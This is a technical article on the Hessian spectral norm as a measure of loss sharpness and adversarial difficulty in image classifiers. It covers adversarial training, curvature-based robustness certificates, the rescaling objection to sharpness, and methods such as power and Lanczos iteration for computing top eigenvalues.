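# The Hessian spectral norm as a measure of loss sharpness and of how hard an adversarial example is

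## Adversarial examples, curvature and the Hessian

The Hessian spectral norm measures how strongly a function curves at a point, in the direction where it curves most. In machine learning, the function is usually a neural network's loss, which measures how badly the network performs. Researchers have interpreted a large norm as a sign that small changes to an image will fool the network and, in one line of work, that the image is hard to learn from. People disagree about these interpretations partly because they use one word for several different quantities.

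### Loss, attack and defence

A classifier with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability to each possible label for an image $x$. The parameters are the weights that training adjusts, and there are often millions of them. The loss $\ell(x, y; \theta)$ measures the classifier's error on $x$ when the correct label is $y$. It is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to $y$. This loss is about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$ and about 4.6 at $p = 0.01$.

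The gradient of the loss is the vector of its first derivatives, and it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and moves them in the opposite direction. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the image, and change the image to increase the loss.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. For every image they tried, they found a change that is hard to see. They called the changed images adversarial examples. Random noise is much less effective. On handwritten digits, the network still got about half right when noise left them hardly readable, while much smaller adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero.

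An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the model's loss rises or its answer becomes wrong. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. For images, it usually caps the change to each pixel value separately, and a common limit is 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why such small changes work. Suppose that a model's score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. If the attacker moves every pixel by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the small shifts add up and change the score by $\epsilon m n$. With 3,072 inputs and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the score changes by about $96m$. The paper uses the same reasoning to derive a one-step attack for neural networks, the fast gradient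 sign method, which adds $\epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$ to the image.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack today, repeats that step on a smaller scale:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x^t, y; \theta))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ projects the image back into the budget whenever a step leaves it. The attack estimates the adversarial loss, the highest loss reachable within the budget, but gives only a lower bound because gradient steps may miss the worst image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that attacks using only gradients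 will rarely do much better than PGD, but conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist.

The same authors wrote defence and attack as one problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x + \delta, y; \theta) \right]$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Adversarial training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, it runs an attack such as PGD against the current model, then updates the weights on the attacked images.

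Adversarial training makes networks partly robust. Mądry and colleagues reached 46 percent accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On the same dataset, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 27 to 64 percent for robust models under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, with a perturbation budget of 8. All of those models are less accurate on unchanged images than an ordinary network with the same architecture. This loss of accuracy is one reason why people want an easily computed geometric quantity that would explain or predict robustness.

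### The Hessian and its summaries

Write $f(z)$ for the loss as a function of some vector $z$, which may be the image or the weights. For a small step $d$, the second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss nearby:

$$f(z + d) \approx f(z) + g^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2} d^\top H d$$

The gradient $g$ gives the slope of the loss, and the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the correction for bending. The curvature along a unit vector $v$ is $v^\top H v$. In the University of Toronto lecture notes *Taylor Approximations*, Grosse explains that the loss curves upwards along $v$ if this value is positive and downwards if it is negative. If the value is zero, the way the loss bends along $v$ depends on higher derivatives.

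A Hessian is symmetric, so it has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, directions along which it only multiplies a vector by a number. That number is the eigenvalue, and it equals the curvature along that eigenvector. A network's Hessian has thousands or millions of eigenvalues, so every study summarizes them with one or a few numbers, though the choice of summary varies between studies.

Take the matrix with rows $(0, 2)$ and $(2, -3)$. Its eigenvalues are 1, along the direction $(2, 1)$, and $-4$, along $(1, -2)$.

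| Statistic | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | largest eigenvalue in absolute value | 4 |
| Top eigenvalue | largest positive eigenvalue | 1 |
| Trace | sum of the eigenvalues (also the sum of the diagonal) | −3 |
| Frobenius norm | square root of the sum of squared eigenvalues | √17, about 4.12 |

The spectral norm of 4 comes from a direction in which the loss curves downward. If the gradient is zero, a step of length 0.1 in that direction lowers the loss by 0.02, while no step of that length can raise it by more than 0.005. The top eigenvalue gives this maximum increase, which the spectral norm would overstate fourfold. If random noise of standard deviation $\rho$ is added to every coordinate, the expected change in loss is $\frac{\rho^2}{2}$ times the trace, which is negative here, so noise would lower the loss on average. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between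 Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) derives both relations in a version that scales each weight's step by the weight's size: average-case sharpness depends on the trace, and worst-case sharpness near a minimum depends on the top eigenvalue.

In high dimension these statistics can rank two models in opposite orders. A Hessian with 3,072 eigenvalues of 0.01 has a larger trace than one with a single eigenvalue of 10 and the rest zero (30.7 against 10), but its spectral norm is a thousand times smaller. A claim about "sharpness", the common word for how fast the loss rises around a point, therefore means little unless it specifies the statistic used.

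### Two spaces

The word "Hessian" is also ambiguous, because the loss depends on both the image and the weights. The input Hessian holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image, which an attacker changes at test time while the weights stay fixed. The parameter Hessian holds the second derivatives with respect to the weights, which training changes while the data stay fixed. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, stress that they use the input Hessian. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, the input Hessian has 3,072 rows and as many eigenvalues. The parameter Hessian of a network with a million weights would have a trillion entries, so researchers estimate its largest eigenvalues without constructing the full matrix.

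The parameter Hessian of the loss over a whole training set is the average of the Hessians of the single examples, so opposite curvatures cancel. If two examples have curvatures of 4 and −4 along the same weight and none along any other, each Hessian has a spectral norm of 4, but their average is zero. The spectral norm of the average is at most the average of the spectral norms, and it can be far below it. The loss over the training set can therefore be flat even when the loss on many individual images is strongly curved.

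Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, measured the parameter and input Hessians of the same networks. For one CIFAR-10 network, they raised the batch size, the number of examples used for each weight update, from 256 to 2,048. The top eigenvalue of the parameter Hessian on the training data rose from 0.62 to 4.30, while that of the input Hessian fell from 12.10 to 0.145. Accuracy on attacked training images dropped from 57 to 18 percent over the same range, although the input figures alone would have suggested that robustness improved.

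In practice, the spectral norm often equals the top eigenvalue. For networks made of convolutional or fully connected layers and ReLUs (units that pass positive values and set negative ones to zero), Yao and colleagues proved that the input Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at almost any input. In parameter space, Grosse notes, large negative eigenvalues tend to disappear early in training because the optimiser descends quickly in those directions. A few large positive eigenvalues and many zero eigenvalues usually remain. This pattern describes the loss averaged over the training set, and the parameter Hessian for one badly misclassified image may not follow it.

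### Where the interest in flat minima came from

Researchers studied curvature in parameter space well before adversarial examples had a name, hoping that it would explain generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. They argued that many weights can be specified less precisely at a flat minimum than at a sharp one, so the network takes fewer bits to describe, which the minimum description length principle favours. They measured flatness by the volume of a box around the weights inside which the outputs hardly change. Unlike a spectral norm, this volume depends on every direction at once. In their first experiment, with 200 noisy training points, networks trained with their algorithm had a lower test error than conventionally trained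 ones in all ten paired runs.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues brought the idea back to prominence in 2016 with *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training data. Large batches lowered test accuracy on all six, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. Because finding the Hessian's eigenvalues required too much computation, they measured sharpness as the largest relative rise in loss within a small box around the final weights. This measure tracks the top eigenvalue when the box is small enough. For the network with the widest accuracy gap, it was 12.8 after small-batch training and 421.8 after large-batch training. The loss rose steeply only within a small subspace, around 5 percent of the dimensions in their example.

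The case for sharpness as a general measure has weakened over time, partly because sharpness in the plain sense depends on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves every output unchanged but quadruples the curvature with respect to the halved weights. Yao and colleagues answered that this problem does not arise when comparing the same model under different training settings. This is a fair defence of their own experiment, but not of sharpness in general. Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested versions of sharpness that such rescaling does not affect. Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or even negative.

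### The two claims

Generalisation is a side issue for what follows. The work on adversarial examples has produced two claims of its own.

One claim is that large curvature marks a fragile model. Yao and colleagues make this claim about the parameter Hessian, saying that large-batch training ends at weights with high curvature and that the resulting models do worse under attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues make it about the input Hessian, and argue that adversarial training protects networks largely because it flattens the loss around each image. Goodfellow and colleagues instead blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, since an attacker can shift a weighted sum of pixels by $\epsilon m n$ even though it has no curvature. The two explanations are compatible because curvature is only one term of the Taylor expansion, and a loss with a large gradient is easy to raise even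 if it has no curvature. A fair test of the fragility claim therefore has to hold the gradient fixed or at least report it.

The other claim is that large curvature indicates a hard adversarial example. This claim compares images under a single model, whereas the fragility claim compares models, and evidence for one does little to support the other. In *SAT*, Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2021) suspected that adversarial training suffers because it starts with adversarial examples that are too difficult. They proposed starting with easy ones, and one of their two difficulty scores is the spectral norm of the parameter Hessian, computed separately for each adversarial image.

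They also pointed out a weakness in that score. With two classes, the second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the model's raw score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. This factor peaks at 0.25 when the model is undecided. It is 0.0099 at both $p = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$, so an image the model gets confidently wrong can show as little curvature as one it gets confidently right.

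## What a bound on curvature proves, and what it leaves open

A theorem supports the fragility claim. It gives a minimum distance that an attacker must move an image to cause an error, based on how far the loss must rise before the model errs, the size of the gradient, and a bound on the curvature.

### How far an attacker must go

Suppose that the model errs only once the loss has risen by $c$. Let $g$ be the norm (length) of the loss gradient with respect to the image, and let the curvature be at most $v$ in every direction, at every point the attacker can reach. The attacker moves the image in a straight line. The slope along the line is at most $g$ at the start and grows by at most $v$ per unit of distance, so after a distance $s$ it is at most $g + vs$. Adding up the slope over a total distance $r$ gives

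$$\ell(x + \delta) - \ell(x) \le g r + \tfrac{1}{2} v r^2, \qquad r = \|\delta\|_2.$$

An error requires the left side to reach $c$, so the right side must reach it too. Solving the quadratic gives

$$r \ge \frac{\sqrt{g^2 + 2vc} - g}{v}.$$

As $v$ goes to zero, this becomes $c/g$, the answer for a straight slope. With $c = 1$, the guaranteed distances are:

| Gradient norm | $v = 0$ | $v = 1$ | $v = 4$ |
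|---|---|---|---|
| $g = 1$ | 1 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| $g = 4$ | 0.25 | 0.243 | 0.225 |

At $g = 1$, raising the curvature from 0 to 4 halves the distance. At $g = 4$, the same increase shortens the distance by only a tenth, and a defender would gain far more by reducing the gradient. Curvature matters when $2vc$ is large compared with $g^2$.

Setting $c = 1$ keeps the arithmetic simple, but this value is too large for two-class cross-entropy, where the model changes its answer when the probability of the correct label falls below one half. The loss at that point is $\log 2$, so $c$ is at most 0.69. With more classes, a probability above one half still guarantees the right answer, so the same threshold gives a valid but conservative bound.

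The derivation uses only upward curvature, so $v$ can be an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. An upper bound on the spectral norm is also valid but can be looser than necessary.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove the same lower bound under different assumptions. They take two classes, Euclidean distance, a correctly classified image and a top eigenvalue $\nu \ge 0$ at that image. They also assume that the loss equals its second-order Taylor approximation. This last assumption is strong: a quadratic function has the same curvature everywhere, so they can measure $\nu$ at the image and use it at any distance. It also gives them an upper bound. An attacker can always move along $u$, the eigenvector with eigenvalue $\nu$, so the smallest successful change is no longer than

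$$\frac{\sqrt{a^2 + 2\nu c} - a}{\nu}, \qquad a = |\nabla \ell(x)^\top u|.$$

The two bounds coincide when the gradient points along $u$. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and $u$ was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 expected for random directions. With $g = c = \nu = 1$, a cosine of 0.43 puts the smallest successful change between 0.73 and 1.05, and a cosine of 0.90 puts it between 0.73 and 0.78. The theorem is therefore fairly precise if the loss is quadratic. The paper also gives a simplified lower bound, $c/g - 2\nu c^2/g^3$, but in the same example it equals $-1$, which is uninformative because the size of a change cannot be negative.

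### Why one measurement is not enough

Real losses are not quadratic, so the curvature at a single point guarantees nothing about the loss further away. For example, the loss $\max(0, 100(s - 0.01))$, where $s$ is the value of one pixel, has zero gradient and zero curvature at $s = 0$. A quadratic approximation at that point would put the nearest error infinitely far away, but the loss rises from 0 to 1 by $s = 0.02$.

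Large curvature at an image doesn't prove that the model is fragile there unless the curvature persists over a long enough distance. For example, the function $0.001\,(1 - \cos(1000 s))$ has a curvature of 1,000 at $s = 0$. A quadratic with that curvature would rise by 1 within a distance of 0.045, but this function never rises by more than 0.002.

ReLU networks come close to the first example. Their raw class scores are piecewise linear in the image, so the Hessian of each score is zero almost everywhere, and the gradient changes only at the boundaries between linear pieces, where it jumps. For this reason, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare gradients a finite distance apart. This captures curvature on a scale that matters to an attacker, but it gives an estimate rather than a bound that holds throughout a region.

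### Curvature certificates

A certificate is a distance within which the model's answer provably cannot change. To compute one from curvature, researchers need a curvature bound $v$ that holds over the whole region the certificate covers.

The theorem in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft, 2020) includes this requirement. It uses the largest norm of the margin's input Hessian anywhere in a ball around the image, where the margin is the difference between the scores of two classes. If that maximum is the same for balls of every size, the theorem reduces to the square-root formula above for Euclidean distance, with the margin in place of $c$. Finding the maximum takes too much computation during training, so the paper's training penalty uses the norm at the image itself, assuming that the margin is close to quadratic nearby. The experiments suggest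 that this penalty helps, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) derived a bound on curvature that holds for every possible image. The Hessian of a network's score is a sum with one term per hidden layer. Each term combines how strongly the image affects that layer, how sharply the layer's activation function bends, and how strongly the layer affects the score. Singla and Feizi bounded each factor using only the network's weights.

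They then looked for the nearest point at which two classes tie, which is hard in general because the score difference can have many dips. But the squared distance to the image is bowl-shaped, and adding a small enough multiple of the score difference keeps it bowl-shaped, so a computer can reliably find the minimum of the sum. The curvature limit determines how large that multiple may be. The minimum gives a valid certificate and, if it falls exactly on the boundary between the classes, the true distance to the nearest error.

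The method's main weakness is that its bound on curvature multiplies the norms of successive weight matrices, so it grows quickly with depth. For ordinary sigmoid networks trained on handwritten digits, the average certified distance was 0.485 with two layers, 0.069 with three and 0.0045 with four. A rival certificate based on slopes averaged 0.195 with four layers. Adding a penalty on the curvature bound to the training loss raised the four-layer average to 1.05, but accuracy on unchanged images fell from 98.4 to 97.4 percent. The method does not cover ReLU networks, except in a variant for two layers.

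Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, proved the square-root formula for the margin directly, without a search. They also noticed that the derivation always starts from the same image, so it is enough to bound how much the gradient at another point can differ from the gradient at that image, relative to the distance between them. This "anchored" bound can be much lower than one that covers every pair of points.

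The main alternative is a Lipschitz certificate, which is the margin divided by its maximum rate of change. Entesari and colleagues worked out when the curvature certificate is larger. Suppose the margin is 1, its gradient at the image has norm 0.5, and its maximum rate of change is 1. The Lipschitz certificate is then 1. The curvature certificate is larger if the curvature limit is below 1, because it takes into account the gentler slope at the image.

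A six-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with a penalty on curvature had a certified accuracy of 52.1 percent at a Euclidean distance of 36/255. A method based on Lipschitz bounds reached 42.7 percent with the same architecture. This distance is small. Spread equally over an image's 3,072 values, it changes each by about 0.65 on the 0 to 255 scale, far below the usual limit of 8 per value.

The same mathematics can also be used to prove that an attack exists. For another six-layer network, this gave an upper limit of 49.74 percent on the share of test images that were robust at this distance, while the certificates covered 47.16 percent. PGD attacks had already reduced accuracy to 48.46 percent, which is a tighter upper limit because each successful attack proves that an image is not robust.

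Randomised smoothing does not depend on the network's own curvature. It classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proves that the smoothed classifier obeys a curvature-like limit whatever the original network is, and works out how much further a certificate reaches if the gradient is also known. If the correct class wins on 99 percent of the noisy copies, the ordinary certificate reaches 2.33 times the standard deviation of the noise, and even a gradient of zero extends it only to about 2.58 times. No certificate based only on the winning share and the gradient can do better, because the paper constructs classifiers that meet its limit exactly. Second-order information apparently helps most where the first-order bound is loose.

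### Curvature and stable step sizes

In parameter space, the spectral norm limits how fast the gradient changes as training moves the weights. Let $L$ be the training loss, $d$ a step from the weights $\theta$, and $u$ the unit vector along the resulting change in the gradient. The mean value theorem, applied to $u^\top \nabla L$ along the step, gives a point $\tilde\theta$ on the segment between $\theta$ and $\theta + d$ at which

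$$\|\nabla L(\theta + d) - \nabla L(\theta)\| = u^\top H(\tilde\theta)\, d \le \|H(\tilde\theta)\|_2 \, \|d\|.$$

The spectral norm is the right statistic here because strong downward curvature changes the gradient as much as equally strong upward curvature. As with images, the relevant Hessian is the one at some point along the step, not necessarily at its start.

Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ takes the step $d = -\eta \nabla L(\theta)$. If the curvature along it is at most $\lambda$, the loss falls by at least

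$$\eta \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta\lambda\right) \|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2,$$

which is positive when $\eta < 2/\lambda$. This is the classical descent lemma. On a quadratic loss the reason for the limit is easy to see, because each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With an eigenvalue of 10, a step size of 0.19 gives a factor of $-0.9$, so the weights overshoot but settle down. A step size of 0.21 gives $-1.1$, and the swings grow.

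Neural networks often train right at this limit. When each update uses the full training set, the top eigenvalue of the parameter Hessian typically rises until it reaches $2/\eta$ and then oscillates around that value, as *Edge Flow* (2026) describes. Training doesn't diverge, because the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) attributes this to the higher-order terms of the loss, which a quadratic model leaves out. With small batches, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* that the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient settles at $2/\eta$ instead. The top eigenvalue for the full training set then generally stays lower.

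The curvature of a trained network thus depends partly on how it was trained. Full-batch gradient descent tends to end with a top eigenvalue near 200 at a step size of 0.01, and near 20 at a step size of 0.1. A comparison between two models should therefore report their step sizes and batch sizes. For adversarial training, it should also report the perturbation budget, since *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) found larger top eigenvalues with larger budgets.

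### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the more basic problem that the Hessian spectral norm depends on how the weights are scaled. They proved that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaling the weights at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian can make the spectral norm arbitrarily large without changing the network's outputs. They reached the same conclusion about the trace.

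A network with two weights is enough to see how this works. Let its score be $z = w_1 w_2 x$, with $x = 1$, a positive correct label, and the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-z})$. With $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, the parameter Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} p(1-p)\,w_2^2 & p(1-p)\,w_1 w_2 - (1-p) \\ p(1-p)\,w_1 w_2 - (1-p) & p(1-p)\,w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Moving the weights from $(1, 1)$ to $(10, 0.1)$ keeps their product at 1, so the network's score for each input doesn't change. The off-diagonal entries of the Hessian stay at $-0.07$. The first diagonal entry falls from 0.197 to 0.002, and the second rises from 0.197 to 19.7.

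| Quantity | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score and predicted probability | 1 and 0.73 | 1 and 0.73 |
| Input Hessian | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| Parameter Hessian, spectral norm | 0.27 | 19.7 |
| Parameter Hessian, trace | 0.39 | 19.7 |
| Step-size limit, 2 / top eigenvalue | 7.4 | 0.10 |
| Top eigenvalue adjusted for weight size | 0.27 | 0.27 |

These networks are equally vulnerable to an attacker, because the loss around every input is identical. Without a rule that fixes the scale of the weights, the raw norm of the parameter Hessian cannot measure robustness or accuracy on new data. The norm is still a good guide to step sizes, since gradient descent updates the weights directly and needs smaller steps at $(10, 0.1)$.

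Rescaling a network can also change which of two examples has the larger Hessian norm and so looks harder. Consider a second example for the same network, $x = -0.9$, also with a positive label, which the network misclassifies. At $(1, 1)$ the Hessian norm is 0.97 for this example and 0.27 for the correctly classified one. At $(10, 0.1)$ the network makes the same predictions, but the order reverses, with norms of 16.7 for the misclassified example and 19.7 for the other. Ranking images by difficulty using the raw norm therefore depends partly on how the network distributes scale between its layers.

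### Measures adjusted for weight size

The usual reply is to measure each weight's step as a fraction of the weight. A step of 0.1 is small for a weight of 10 but doubles a weight of 0.1. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this adaptive sharpness does not change under any rescaling of individual weights that preserves the network's function. Its worst-case version uses the Hessian with each entry $H_{ij}$ multiplied by $|w_i||w_j|$. In the two-weight network, this matrix is the same at $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$. The adjustment also makes the ranking of the two examples consistent again. Relative sharpness does the same for whole layers by multiplying the trace of a layer's Hessian by the squared norm of its weights.

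Other proposals remove the dependence on scale differently. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) takes the lowest Hessian trace among all equivalent rescalings, which in the two-weight network is the value at $(1, 1)$. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures distance between weight settings by how much the predicted probabilities change. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses only the proportions of the eigenvalues. Rescaling doesn't change these proportions within one layer, because it multiplies all of that layer's eigenvalues by the same factor.

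A less drastic option is to keep ordinary sharpness but add the size of the weights to the measure. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) does this, arguing that rescaling to lower one often raises the other. This is only a partial remedy, because in the two-weight network both terms are larger at $(10, 0.1)$ than at $(1, 1)$, although the function is the same.

Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its scores drives adaptive sharpness towards zero. Changing the two weights from $(1, 1)$ to $(3, 3)$ multiplies every score by nine and leaves every decision unchanged, but the adjusted top eigenvalue falls from 0.27 to 0.019. This happens because the confidence term $p(1-p)$ nearly vanishes when the model is almost certain. Normalising the scores before computing the loss removes this effect. Even then,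 the remaining differences in sharpness may not predict anything, as the vision transformers showed.

### A closed-form bound for smooth networks

Some recent work tries to explain what makes the parameter Hessian's top eigenvalue large in the first place. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, derived an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer, two classes and smooth activation functions. It uses a general fact about $D$ numbers with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, here the eigenvalues of a Hessian with $D$ parameters:

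$$\lambda_{\max} \le \mu + \sqrt{D - 1}\,\sigma, \qquad \mu = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{D}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H^2)}{D} - \mu^2.$$

Both traces have explicit formulas in terms of the weights and the data, so computing the bound doesn't require calculating any eigenvalues. The bound is exact if one eigenvalue is positive and the rest are zero. It is looser when several are large. For example, with ten eigenvalues of 1 and 990 of zero, the bound is about 3.2, while the largest eigenvalue is 1.

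In the formulas, the bound grows with the size of the weights between the hidden layer and the output, the width of the hidden layer, the number of training examples and the overlap between those examples, measured by their inner products. Part of the dependence on the number of examples arises because Omae and colleagues sum the loss over the training set instead of averaging it, so duplicating every example doubles the bound without changing the network.

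Across 353 trained solutions, the bound stayed close to the numerically calculated top eigenvalue. These were very small networks, with three hidden units and 13 parameters, trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. The 10% of solutions with the largest bounds had a lower median test score and much more variable results. The norm of the output weights rose with the bound, while the norm of the input weights showed no clear relation to it. It is unknown whether the bound stays close to the top eigenvalue in deep networks with millions of weights.

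The bound describes the Hessian at one setting of the weights, so it replaces a numerical calculation but guarantees nothing about a region of weights. It also approaches zero as the network fits every training example with complete confidence, so a badly overfitted network can look perfectly flat. Omae and colleagues caution that sharpness alone may not explain generalisation in such extreme cases.

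## How the largest curvature is computed

Storing the parameter Hessian of a network with a million weights would take about four terabytes, and finding its eigenvalues with a standard routine would take around $10^{18}$ operations. The input Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image has only 9.4 million entries and fits in memory, but filling it in column by column takes 3,072 derivative calculations for every image. Researchers therefore use methods that need only the product of the Hessian and a vector, which can be computed without forming the matrix.

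### Hessian-vector products

Choose a vector $v$ that doesn't depend on $z$, the image or the weights. The inner product of the gradient $g$ with $v$ is a single number, and the gradient of that number is the product $Hv$:

$$\nabla_z (g^\top v) = Hv.$$

A program runs one backward pass to compute $g$ and records the calculation. It then takes the inner product of $g$ and $v$ and runs a second backward pass through the record. For example, $f(z_1, z_2) = 2z_1z_2 - 1.5z_2^2$ has gradient $(2z_2,\ 2z_1 - 3z_2)$. Its Hessian is the earlier example matrix, with rows $(0, 2)$ and $(2, -3)$ and eigenvalues 1 and $-4$. With $v = (1, 0)$, the inner product is $2z_2$ and its gradient is $(0, 2)$, the first column of the Hessian.

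*Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1994) showed how to compute the product of the Hessian and a vector exactly, with about as much computation as a gradient requires. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), which describes a software library for measuring the Hessians of large networks, gives the same estimate for computing the product with two backward passes.

Memory can be a bigger problem than time. Andreyev and Beneventano needed 14 GB to train a network with two million weights, but about 70 GB to estimate its top eigenvalue on 32,000 images. Splitting the images into chunks and adding up the products reduces the memory needed. Some fast code also doesn't support the second backward pass. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, note that Flash Attention, a widely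 used program for the attention layers of language models, typically doesn't provide second derivatives. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) uses a plain attention program for its curvature measurements instead.

### Power iteration

Power iteration starts with any unit vector, multiplies it by $H$, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. At each step, $v^\top H v$ estimates the eigenvalue. On the example matrix, starting from $(1, 0)$, it gives:

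| Multiplications so far | Unit vector $v$ | $v^\top H v$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | −3 |
| 2 | (0.55, −0.83) | −3.92 |
| 3 | (−0.42, 0.91) | −3.995 |
| 4 | (0.45, −0.89) | −3.9997 |

The starting vector is a mixture of the two eigenvectors. Each multiplication leaves the part along $(2, 1)$ unchanged and multiplies the part along $(1, -2)$ by $-4$, so the second part soon dominates. The vector changes sign at every step because the eigenvalue $-4$ is negative.

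Power iteration finds the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value. If $H$ has eigenvalues 1 and $-4$, the length of $Hv$ converges to 4, the spectral norm, and $v^\top H v$ converges to $-4$. Neither is the top eigenvalue, which is 1. Running the method again on $H + 4I$, whose eigenvalues are 5 and 0, gives 5, and subtracting 4 gives the top eigenvalue.

The eigenvalue's sign matters most for single examples and early in training, before the large negative eigenvalues of the parameter Hessian disappear. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) found that in a ResNet-32, a common image network with 32 layers, they disappeared within 400 steps, less than 1 percent of training.

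The speed of power iteration depends on the gap between the two largest eigenvalues in absolute value. With eigenvalues of 10 and 9.9, each step shrinks the component along the second eigenvector by only 1 percent relative to the component along the first, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 460 steps. With eigenvalues of 4 and $-4$, the vector never converges. Kalra and colleagues report that iterative methods can need hundreds of steps on real networks and sometimes fail to converge.

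### Lanczos iteration

Unlike power iteration, which keeps only the latest vector, Lanczos iteration keeps them all and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. After $k$ Hessian-vector products, it has $k$ perpendicular directions. Restricted to the space they span, the Hessian becomes a small $k \times k$ matrix with nonzero entries only on the diagonal and next to it. The extreme eigenvalues of this matrix quickly approach those of the full Hessian, at both the positive and the negative end.

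Two products give both eigenvalues of the example matrix exactly. Starting from $(1, 0)$, the second direction is $(0, 1)$, and the small matrix is the Hessian itself, so its eigenvalues are 1 and $-4$. Power iteration needed more products to approximate one of them.

Rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular to each other, which can produce false copies of eigenvalues. Ghorbani and colleagues corrected for this by making each new vector perpendicular to all earlier ones again, and Wang and Roberts (2024) used a similar correction in *Can Stability Be Detrimental?*. This correction requires storing every vector, and for a network with ten million weights, 90 vectors take 3.6 GB.

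Ghorbani and colleagues used 90 steps to estimate the distribution of all the eigenvalues, which takes more steps than finding only the largest one. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a single run of the estimate took about half as long as training the network.

The method takes much less computation in input space, where the vectors have only 3,072 entries for CIFAR images. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) used it to look for backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants by altering and mislabelling some of the training images. The published code runs ten Lanczos steps by default, with two gradient calculations per batch for each Hessian-vector product. In some poisoned CIFAR-10 networks, the second or third eigenvector matched the trigger better than the first, so power iteration for the top eigenvalue alone would have missed the best match.

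Granziol's code multiplies every image's Hessian by the same vector and averages the results. This makes sense for a trigger that appears in the same place in many images, but it doesn't measure how sharply the loss curves around any one image.

### Finite differences along one direction

Curvature along a single direction can also come from three loss values. Let $\ell(t)$ be the loss after moving a distance $t$ along a unit vector $v$. For a small distance $a$,

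$$\frac{\ell(t+a) + \ell(t-a) - 2\ell(t)}{a^2} \approx v^\top H v,$$

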